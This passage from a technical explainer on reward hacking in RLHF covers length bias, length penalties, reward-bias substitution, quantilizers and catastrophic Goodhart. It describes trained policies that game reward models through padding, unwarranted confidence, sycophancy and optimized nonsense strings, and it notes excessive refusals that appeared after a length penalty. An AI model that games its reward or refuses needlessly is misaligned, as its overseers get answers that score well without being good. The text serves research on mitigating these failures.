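A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character was also fairly effective, but less reliable. Reward models use different scales, so the same penalty barely affected one model and made another less accurate at judging AI systems. The curve adapts to each model's scale, but the correction assumes that longer answers are no better on average. If they contain more useful detail, the correction removes the reward for that detail along with the bias.

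### Changing what the policy maximizes

Singhal and colleagues also tested several changes to PPO that left the reward model alone. Their length penalty changes the reward R to

R′ = R + (1 − length / N) × σ

where N is a maximum length and σ is the standard deviation of recent rewards. Reward scaling instead subtracts the recent average reward and divides by σ. A third change replaces answers above a length limit with other answers from the same batch, so the policy never learns from the long ones. The table shows average lengths in tokens, with win rates against standard PPO in brackets.

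| Change to PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward scaling | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 (44%) |
| Omitting long answers | 127 (48%) | failed | failed |
| KL coefficient tripled | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |

In the failed runs, the reward did not rise during training, and stricter limits generally made this worse. This may be partly because the policy could learn little besides length from these reward models, so a penalty left it with almost nothing to learn. Something else must also matter, because the length penalty failed on Stack, where reward was least correlated with length, and worked on RLCD.

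In these runs, reward scaling was much like changing the KL coefficient, beta. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't affect the best policy, and dividing by σ, which stayed fairly constant, changes the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward. On WebGPT and Stack, the results with reward scaling resemble those with the tripled coefficient.

#### A length penalty for DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty, so Park and colleagues added one to the objective that DPO comes from:

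average reward − α × average length − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The best policy for this objective has the same form as before, with r − α × length in place of r:

policy(y) = reference(y) × exp((r(x, y) − α × length(y)) / beta) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = beta × log ratio(y) + α × length(y) + beta × log Z(x)

When this goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, Z(x) cancels as it does in ordinary DPO. The predicted log-odds that people prefer answer A to answer B are then

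beta × (log ratio of A − log ratio of B) + α × (length of A − length of B)

The last term attributes part of people's choices to length, so the policy learns less from pairs in which the longer answer won. Suppose α = 0.01, the log ratios are equal, and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer. The formula then gives the correct choice a probability of 62% based on length alone, so the pair has a weight of 0.38 in the update, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62.

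At the same beta, the length penalty made answers much shorter on both HH and the Reddit summaries. Win rates rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its bias toward long ones put the penalized models at a disadvantage.

#### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Subtracting a length penalty can make a short, bad answer score higher than a good one. Suppose a good answer of average length earns 0.5 and a nearly empty answer earns 0.1. If the penalty is proportional to length and equals 0.5 at the average length, the good answer scores 0 and the nearly empty one still scores about 0.1. When Li and colleagues subtracted penalties of various strengths during training, answers quickly became shorter and the task reward fell every time.

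Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward instead:

rescaled reward = R / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With the chosen α of 0.33, the good answer in the example keeps a reward of 0.38, and the nearly empty one still gets at most 0.1. An answer twice the average length needs about 25% more reward to match one of average length. Each answer's length is compared with that of other answers to the same prompt, so a difficult question that needs a long answer doesn't automatically get a larger penalty.

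The formula only works if rewards are never negative. Otherwise, making an answer longer would increase a negative reward by moving it closer to zero. Li and colleagues therefore compare each answer's score with that of a reference answer and convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1.

α was set using a short trial run, as the largest value that met one condition at least 99.9% of the time. The condition was that an answer with average length and the highest reward in its group should not get a below-average score, because training would then discourage the policy from giving good answers. An α of 1 shortened answers further but lost much of the improvement over the starting model.

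The rescaled chat runs described earlier used GR³, which kept answers close to their original length and scored at least as well as ordinary GRPO. Length rose early in training and then fell, whereas under GRPO it kept rising. The researchers suggest that shorter answers concentrate the reward on the tokens that matter most.

### Length control in production models

Some published training methods for large models also include explicit length terms. Li and colleagues give the formulas for two of these methods, DAPO and the one used to train Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi k1.5.

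Kimi k1.5 adds a term to the reward that depends on where an answer's length falls between the shortest and longest answers in its group. If a group's answers range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, the term for a correct answer is 0.5 at 1,000 tokens, 0 at 2,000 and −0.5 at 3,000. A wrong answer gets the same penalty for being long but no bonus for being short. When Li and colleagues tried this term in their own setup, training collapsed, so its success seems to depend on other details of the training.

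DAPO penalizes length only when an answer approaches a fixed limit. With a limit of 16,000 tokens and a buffer of 4,000, the penalty would start at 12,000 tokens, reach −0.5 at 14,000 and stay at −1 from 16,000 onward. This discourages extremely long answers, but an answer can double from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens without penalty.

These two methods are for training on problems with checkable answers. For chat, T-Tech and NVIDIA also control length directly, and T-Tech combines this with a higher KL coefficient.

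### Why not just raise the KL coefficient?

The table compares a length penalty with a stronger KL penalty, each set to reduce length growth by three quarters. It uses the earlier model with two independent, normally distributed features, where one standard deviation of length adds 0.2 to the reward and one of quality adds 0.1. The reward gains don't include the length penalty.

| Setting | Length growth, in standard deviations | Gain from length | Gain from quality | Length share |
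|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta = 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Beta = 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 80% |
| Beta = 0.2, length penalty of 0.15 per standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |

Unlike a higher beta, the length penalty reduces only the gain from length, so it can lower both length growth and the length share. It also leaves the policy further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.16 nats instead of 0.04, because the quality improvement adds to the divergence.

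Park and colleagues' length-penalized DPO models showed this pattern, and Singhal and colleagues' RLCD runs were consistent with it. In those runs, the length penalty and the tripled KL coefficient led to the same average reward, 5.2, but answers grew by 13 tokens with the length penalty and by 38 with the stronger KL penalty. The two policies had nearly equal win rates, so the shorter answers were not clearly better. In *ODIN*'s experiments, a larger KL coefficient also prevented excessive length but lowered the policy's score.

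The KL penalty is still necessary with a length penalty. In Shen and colleagues' PPO experiments on Reddit summaries, the average length was 220 tokens without the KL penalty and 51 with it. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

### When shortening makes answers worse

The table assumes that length and quality are independent. If their correlation is 0.3, the same length penalty reduces the improvement in quality from 0.8 to about 0.58 standard deviations. Raising beta to 0.8 instead would reduce the improvement to 0.2, so the penalty is still the better choice.

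Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured this cost on WebGPT in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They compared an ordinary reward model with one trained on length-balanced data and one that used ODIN's two heads. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1% with balancing and to 57.9% with ODIN. Both corrected models did better on data the researchers call length-neutral, so the loss came from the prompts mentioned earlier, for which people reliably favor longer answers.

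They propose letting the prompt decide how much length should count. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's length score and adds a third head that reads only the prompt:

reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

A request for a detailed explanation can then have a larger weight than a simple factual question. This reward model was 63.2% accurate, slightly better than the ordinary one. Bu and colleagues trained a policy against each reward model and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward.

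| Policy | Answer length | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no RLHF | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Ordinary reward | 261 | – | – | – |
| Length-balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| ALBM | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

Balancing made answers much shorter than the SFT model's and lost more often than it won. ODIN nearly tied overall, with more wins than losses on length-neutral questions and more losses than wins on the others. ALBM did better than the ordinary reward on both kinds of question while removing about half of the length growth. GPT-4o's judgments may favor longer answers, which would exaggerate the losses from balancing, but this bias can't explain ALBM's advantage over the ordinary reward, which produced longer answers.

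ODIN did poorly here but well on OpenAssistant. When Kim and colleagues tried it with a 3-billion-parameter model, the resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12%, below the SFT model's 17%. Whether ODIN helps seems to depend on the data and the model, and perhaps on how carefully researchers tune it.

In math, the effect on accuracy depends on how the penalty defines a long answer. A fixed limit mainly lowers accuracy on hard problems, as the earlier comparison showed. DLER, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with such a limit, likewise fell from 52.4% to 49.5% on AIME 2024 but improved slightly on MATH-500. Another method penalizes correct answers more when they are long relative to others in their group. In tests by Li and colleagues, it matched ordinary GRPO on AIME 2024 but scored 60.5% on MATH-500, compared with 87.2% for GRPO. This relative penalty led the model to reason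 too little on problems it could otherwise solve.

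## Does the gaming move elsewhere when length is penalized?

Penalizing length can move the gaming to another trait. In one experiment, a length penalty shortened answers but also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that the policy had switched from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. The experiment shows that a strong length penalty can do harm, but it is weaker evidence for that switch.

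### A penalty that shortened answers and raised confidence

The researchers used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model already tuned for chat, for 600 steps with a KL coefficient (beta) of 0.02. The reward was a recent Skywork reward model's score minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
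|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

They asked the model 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that each answer was right. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The last row shows sycophancy, measured as the share of correct answers that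 the model replaced with wrong ones after a user questioned them.

With the 8-point penalty, the changes in the first five rows were statistically significant. MMLU accuracy and the sycophancy rate did not change reliably. With the 4-point penalty, the effects on confidence and accuracy were at or near the threshold of significance.

The runs without a length penalty used the same reward model, data and number of steps, and confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. This rules out 600 steps of RLHF alone as the cause of the damage in the penalized runs. It doesn't show that RLHF generally leaves confidence unchanged. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that models were more overconfident after RLHF than before it, and longer training might have had the same effect here.

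There was also little length growth to remove, since answers grew by only 12 tokens without a penalty. The 4-point penalty brought them slightly below their starting length, and the 8-point penalty brought them 22 tokens below it. The clear damage therefore came from making answers shorter than the original model's, which is a harsher intervention than cancelling growth.

### Moved pressure or lost content?

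Reward models tend to favor confident answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that they give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of quality, and *One Bias After Another* found that a bias toward overconfidence persists in newer reward models. Expressing doubt also makes answers longer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research from 2025 in which models wrote longer answers when they were uncertain. A length penalty therefore adds to the pressure on the policy to stop hedging.

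Suppose a hedge takes 12 tokens. Under the stronger penalty, leaving it out raises the reward by 0.96 points, plus anything the reward model adds for sounding sure. At a beta of 0.02, the KL penalty would cancel those 0.96 points only if leaving out the hedge added 48 nats of divergence. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, so the real imbalance was probably smaller. Even so, the KL penalty is unlikely to preserve hedges. The reference model already writes many answers without them, so dropping them requires little divergence, as adding a paragraph often does.

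A simpler explanation is that a policy that has learned to be brief may skip facts or reasoning that would have led it to the right answer. The steady MMLU score is consistent with this, because MMLU answers are single letters and can't be shortened. But trivia answers are also only a few words long, so brevity alone shouldn't remove the answer itself.

The figures fit a mixture of the two explanations. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 without a penalty to 0.43 with the stronger one. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase, and higher confidence accounts for 0.04. Lost content could explain the lower accuracy, but it doesn't obviously explain the higher confidence.

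The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval under the stronger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the four runs may have differed widely. The table also gives a calibration error of 0.41 and a gap of 0.43 between average confidence and accuracy. The error can't be smaller than the gap if both are computed on the same answers, so the two figures must cover slightly different sets. If some replies had no readable confidence and were counted as wrong, formatting failures would explain a few points of the fall in accuracy.

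The researchers acknowledge that they did not test directly whether the reward for stated confidence increased on the trained policy's answers. They also did not measure how often the policy declined to answer. A more direct test would apply the same length penalty with a reward model corrected for its bias toward confidence. If accuracy still fell, exploitation of that bias would be an unlikely cause.

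### What reward models favor at equal length

Gaming can move only if the reward model overvalues something besides length, and there is good evidence that current reward models do. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) of the same Skywork reward model that the paper used for training. They rewrote answers to add particular features without changing the length, then compared the reward model's choices with those of a strong language model acting as a judge. For 10 of 17 features, the reward model favored the rewritten version and the judge did not. These features included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The audit doesn't show that a policy would learn to use them.

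Bharadwaj and colleagues also found strong preferences for other features of style. Their models chose the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people usually agreed, so this preference is not necessarily an error. Jargon and vagueness are more worrying, since reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs testing those features. General-purpose models acting as judges chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about 50% of the time.

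The training data is partly the cause. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators preferred the one with the list 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. As with length, a small bias in the labels can become a larger one in the reward model.

Only a few studies have looked for new forms of gaming after a length penalty. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tested the length penalty of Singhal and colleagues on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, GPT-4's preference for the penalized policy still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. This is independent evidence that a length penalty doesn't end reward hacking. But the refusals appear only as examples, without a comparison to the unpenalized policy, so the penalty may not have caused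 them.

Work on text classification provides a clearer precedent. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) added training examples on which a model's usual shortcut fails. When these examples made up about 1% of the data or less, models stopped using that shortcut but adopted a new one instead of the feature the researchers wanted. The method also worked less well when the desired feature was hard to extract from the text. Quality is much harder to extract than length, so a reward model corrected for length could plausibly switch to another shortcut too.

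#### Two biases can also fall together

Penalizing one trait doesn't have to increase another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy made it worse on both. If the two rise together, a length penalty might also reduce sycophancy.

Other data suggest instead that a length penalty could favor replies that endorse the user's behavior. The data cover 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users who had described a conflict and whom other users judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post, perhaps because explaining to someone why they were wrong takes more words. However, when the models gave only a verdict on who was at fault, whether they sided with the poster was not reliably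 related to the length of their full reply.

Another option is to correct several traits at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs of answers in which the one that exaggerated a trait was labeled as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their overall accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. These measurements used fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show how a policy trained on the corrected reward would behave.

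### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Corrections such as post-hoc calibration use a fixed set of answers to estimate how much the score rises with length. The corrected score no longer rises with length on that set, so the correction appears to work when tested there. But the policy trains on its own answers, where length may relate differently to quality and other traits.

Consider a reward that is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each measured in standard deviations. Assume that all three are normally distributed across the reference model's answers, and that confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Removing length from the reward then changes the best policy's average for each trait by

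change = −(correlation with length) / beta

At a beta of 1, length falls by one standard deviation. The effect on the other two traits depends on the reference model:

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Success with a side effect | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
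| Harmful substitution | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the substitution row, longer answers contain more hedging and are slightly better, so removing the reward for length raises confidence and lowers quality. The researchers interpret their GRPO experiment this way. In the overcorrection row, quality falls while confidence stays the same, as it would if shorter answers lost content.

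#### The two theorems

Suppose that the three traits are uncorrelated in the developer's fixed set of answers. The four rows then share the same set, reward model and correction, and differ only in the reference model. Every test on that set therefore gives the same result in all four rows, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it, yet the correction can lead to any of the four outcomes. The impossibility theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* states that such cases exist.

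A second theorem gives a test that compares the best policy for the original reward with the best policy for the corrected one. The change in average true quality and the change in every other unwanted trait are together enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those changes define the outcomes. The test is hard to carry out in practice because developers have only rough measures of true quality and no complete list of unwanted traits.

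The impossibility result proves that tests on a fixed set can fail, but not how often they do. It also applies only when the fixed set differs from the reference model's own answers. If a developer samples from the reference model and knows beta, they can weight each answer by exp(reward / beta) to estimate what the best policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the policy favors answers that the reference model rarely gives.

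The paper also defines substitution more broadly than the word suggests, as any change in another unwanted trait, even a decrease, that comes without an improvement in true quality. In the example used to prove the theorem, length and the second trait are positively correlated, so the corrected policy exploits the second trait less than before, which few people would describe as gaming that has moved elsewhere.

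Corrections can also change the scale of the reward, which changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. A benchmark that checks only which answer ranks higher can't detect this, so a correction may seem to make a policy better or worse when the cause is a stronger or weaker effective KL penalty.

### Re-testing a published correction

The researchers also re-tested Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration, which fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them with five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so by the usual measure the calibration worked.

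But best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, and within a prompt the results were different. The table gives the average correlation within prompts before and after calibration. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate of the answers each model picked after calibration against those it picked before.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before → after | Grade-school math, before → after | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
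|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.02 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 0.03 → 0.15 | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 0.02 → 0.11 | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | −0.01 → 0.13 | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 51.2% |

On AlpacaEval, all four newer reward models ended up favoring shorter answers to the same prompt. On math problems, all four ended up favoring longer answers, and did so more strongly than they had previously favored either longer or shorter ones.

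For example, suppose one question gets answers of about 100 tokens that average 1 point, and another gets answers of about 300 tokens that average 3 points. Among answers to the same question, length doesn't affect the score. A curve fitted to all the answers together still rises by 0.01 points per token. If two answers to the same question differ by 100 tokens, subtracting the curve takes one more point off the longer one, which creates a bias against length that wasn't there before. The opposite would happen on math problems if harder ones get longer answers and lower scores, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

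The consequences were mostly small, with every win rate within two points of 50%. The two clear losses were about as large as the clear gain for the smallest Skywork model. The worst result was in math, where the share of correct answers chosen by the AllenAI model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The re-test shows that a correction can miss its target, but it measured no trait except length and so doesn't show that gaming moved to another one.

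The method from *One Bias After Another* did better. It compares long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates them, and removes it. On AlpacaEval, the correlation within prompts moved toward zero for all five reward models. The chosen answers won more than half the time for four of them, but only 46.2% of the time for the AllenAI model. Three researchers worked on both papers, so this is not an independent test of the method.

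### What 30 published corrections left unmeasured

The same paper surveys 30 works on reducing biases in preference training, most of them concerned with length, and finds that none gave enough evidence to establish success. In five, quality seemed to fall in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the re-test. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other traits to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen either did not measure the correction's effect on a policy's quality or did not isolate it.

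The length-penalized DPO of Park and colleagues is one of the five. On the Reddit summaries at a beta of 0.05, the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, while *Reward Bias Substitution* estimates that it was significant.

The survey's standard is strict, and a method that doesn't meet it hasn't necessarily failed. Several of the twelve had good results on length-controlled measures. But none of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence, which is the trait that changed in the GRPO experiment. The evidence for the successful length controls described earlier has the same gap, because a model's chat benchmark score can improve while its answers become more overconfident.

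The researchers recommend testing a corrected reward model with best-of-n or a short training run, using at least two reference models from different families, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. This takes modest extra work for anyone who already trains policies, but a good result is evidence only about the traits measured. For example, those three measures could have missed the excessive refusals that appeared after the earlier PPO length penalty.

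## Which kinds of gaming does soft optimization permit?

Soft optimization improves a score while limiting how far behavior moves from a trusted starting distribution. Examples include the KL penalty, best-of-n and early stopping. These methods mostly prevent exploits that the reference model almost never produces, unless the reward model overrates them enormously. They do much less to prevent faults that the reference model already shows often, such as padding.

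### How common an exploit is and how much it pays

An exploit here is any kind of answer that the reward model scores higher than it deserves. The KL divergence needed to make an exploit more common depends on how often the reference model already produces it. The table shows the divergence at which each exploit would make up half of all answers. The last column shows how many extra points the exploit would need to match the reward per nat of padding that earns one point.

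| Exploit | Share of the reference model's answers | KL divergence to reach half | Extra points needed to match padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 20% | 0.22 nats | 1 |
| An unusual style | 1% | 1.6 nats | 4.4 |
| A bizarre answer | 0.0001% | 6.2 nats | 17 |
| An optimized nonsense string | about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ | 669 nats | 1,800 |

The first three shares are made up, and the last comes from a real string described below. A rare exploit can still beat padding, but only if the reward model overrates it by far more.

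### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a form of soft optimization that limits the risk of rare disasters, however badly the score overrates them. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. For a language model, the reference model can supply the distribution.

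The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. The top fraction q contains a share q of the reference model's probability, and the quantilizer spreads its whole probability over that part. No answer can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If h(y) is the harm done by answer y, and harm is never negative, then

quantilizer's expected harm = Σ quantilizer(y) × h(y) ≤ Σ (reference(y) / q) × h(y) = (1/q) × reference model's expected harm

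The proof does not use the score, so the bound holds even if the most harmful answers score highest. Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

At q = 1/8, a disaster with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model has a probability of at most eight in a million. But suppose 20% of the reference model's answers are padded and the reward model scores all of them above the rest. The padded share then rises from 20% to 100%, because the top eighth consists entirely of padded answers. The bound is 8 × 20% = 160%, so it doesn't limit padding in this case.

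Best-of-8 has the same worst-case limit, because a disaster is at most eight times as likely to appear among eight samples as in one. It would choose a padded answer whenever at least one of the eight was padded, which would happen 83% of the time.

A KL limit caps the probability of rare answers much less tightly than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 has a KL divergence of at most ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, from its base distribution. Another policy with the same KL limit could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 18%, because KL divergence averages the log ratio over answers instead of limiting it for each one.

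#### What the guarantee assumes

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the conditions for the guarantee. The trusted behavior must do little unmeasured harm on average, and the score may omit harms but not large benefits. If the score can omit harms and benefits of any size, large benefits could offset large harms in the average, and only imitating the trusted behavior keeps a guarantee.

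Padding fits the first condition poorly. If a padded answer is 0.1 points worse and 20% of the reference model's answers are padded, the average harm is 0.02 points. At q = 1/8, the guarantee limits average harm to 0.16 points, which is more than the 0.1 that would result from padding every answer.

Carey also tested quantilizers trained on human play in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, a pinball game, an agent could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning agents on the true objective in all three tasks, but avoiding the worst exploits didn't reliably make them better than imitating the human players. They did substantially better than imitation in only one task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two.

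*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the more basic problem of where to get a trusted distribution. It compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Padding is more like a heap in which a fifth of the apples are bruised and the score favors bruised ones. The paper also warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the method fails, possibly suddenly.

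### When the reward error has extreme values

A KL penalty can also fail on rare answers, depending on how the errors in the reward model's score are distributed. Kwa and colleagues treat the score as true quality plus an error. They ask whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³ for large t, and that the highest scores are all errors. The policy could make answers scoring above 1,000 a million times more likely, raising their share from one in a billion to one in a thousand. These answers score 1,500 on average, so the average reward would rise by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If the policy instead raised the share of answers scoring above one million to one in a million, the average reward would rise by the same amount, with a KL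 divergence of only 0.00003 nats. True quality would barely change in either case, because nearly all the answers would be the same as before.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Aouad and colleagues prove that if rewards are normally distributed instead, a budget of K nats can raise the average reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations, or 0.16 for the 0.013 nats in the example.

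Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, lowering beta raises the best policy's true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. A high score in this case usually reflects some real quality as well as some error. They also drew quality and error at random and selected the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 samples. True quality kept rising with a normally distributed error, but with moderately heavy-tailed errors it usually rose at first and began to fall at a few hundred or a thousand samples.

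They also produced the failure in PPO by adding an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward model's score. The training code adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. The policy first wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual, then text that used it a very large number of times, and its score passed one billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find a low-divergence exploit whenever one exists.

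#### Searching for extreme scores in a real reward model

Real reward models did not look heavy-tailed in tests by Kwa and colleagues, who sampled 16,000 texts from Llama 2 7B Chat and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B. The scores were roughly normal. Scores for completely random tokens were harder to interpret, but a policy that starts from a chat model is unlikely to produce those.

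Because sampling rarely finds extreme cases, they also ran a search that changes tokens to raise the score. The best string scored 2.24, but its log probability under Llama 2 was about −1,340. A policy that used this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2 would have a KL divergence of

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

The paper gives the gain in reward as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.0257, but the product is 0.019. The printed figure would be right if Llama 2's average reward were −0.3329 instead of 0.3329. Either way, the policy gains about 0.02 points for more than 13 nats, or less than 0.002 points per nat.

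Length growth raises reward far more per nat of KL divergence than the nonsense string does. By the earlier estimates, it added about 0.15 points per nat on WebGPT and 1.7 on RLCD in the experiments of Singhal and colleagues. The nonsense string adds roughly a hundredth or a thousandth as much per nat, though the exact ratios mean little because the reward models use different scales.

A more successful search would narrow the gap but not close it. The gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found scored about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. If those strings were as improbable as this one, using them 1% of the time would raise the average reward by 0.26 points for the same 13 nats, or 0.02 points per nat.

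### Why length is a different case

Length growth comes from a modest error that is common in the reference model's text, so it requires neither a heavy-tailed error nor a rare answer. The error is also related to quality, since longer answers are often more complete, and this violates the independence assumption in the reassuring theorem.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality, and show that weakening the assumption can break the result. In their counterexample, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for very good and very bad answers, but has a large random error for answers with quality between −1 and 1. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers with lucky errors, so harder selection can't push average quality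 above 1 in the limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among middling answers the better ones still score higher, so it should be 1.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when quality and error are related and both normally distributed. Let a be the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Among answers that score above a high threshold m, average quality is approximately

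(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and no covariance, quality rises by 0.67 for each extra point of score. A covariance of 0.3 lowers this to 0.62. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the outcome benign because quality keeps rising even as the score becomes less informative about which of the selected answers is better.

For length, this suggests that an error positively related to quality isn't dangerous in itself. But in the normal model, quality either always rises with the score or always falls, whereas in the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues, it rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues found.

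That pattern would appear if quality rose with length up to a point and then fell. Suppose length is normally distributed, and an answer that is L standard deviations longer than average has quality 0.2 × L − 0.1 × L². Among the reference model's answers, longer ones are better on average. If the policy shifts average length by s standard deviations, average quality changes by 0.2 × s − 0.1 × s², and the KL divergence is s² / 2.

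| Increase in length, in standard deviations | KL divergence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 nats | +0.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 nats | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 nats | −0.3 |

The benefit peaks at half a nat and is gone at two nats, well within the range RLHF normally uses. A reward model that learned only the upward trend would keep rewarding longer answers throughout that range.

The outcome is worse when large errors occur mainly on bad answers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong law in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be larger for worse answers, and selection drives quality to its minimum. Padding is much milder, because at worst it usually makes a reasonable answer too long.

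### Would another penalty stop length growth?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend replacing the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence. This is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's answers, minus 1. It grows much faster than KL divergence as the policy's answers become less likely under the reference model. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100. But if the policy always continues at a point where the reference model stops half the time, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats and the chi-squared divergence is only 1.

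The best policy under a chi-squared penalty multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that rises linearly with reward, rather than exponentially as under a KL penalty. The table compares the two penalties, each with a coefficient of 0.25, on the earlier example of a concise answer (reward 1), a padded one (2) and gibberish (5).

| Answer | Reference model | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Quantilizer, q = 1/8 |
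|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 70% | 3% | 28% | 0% |
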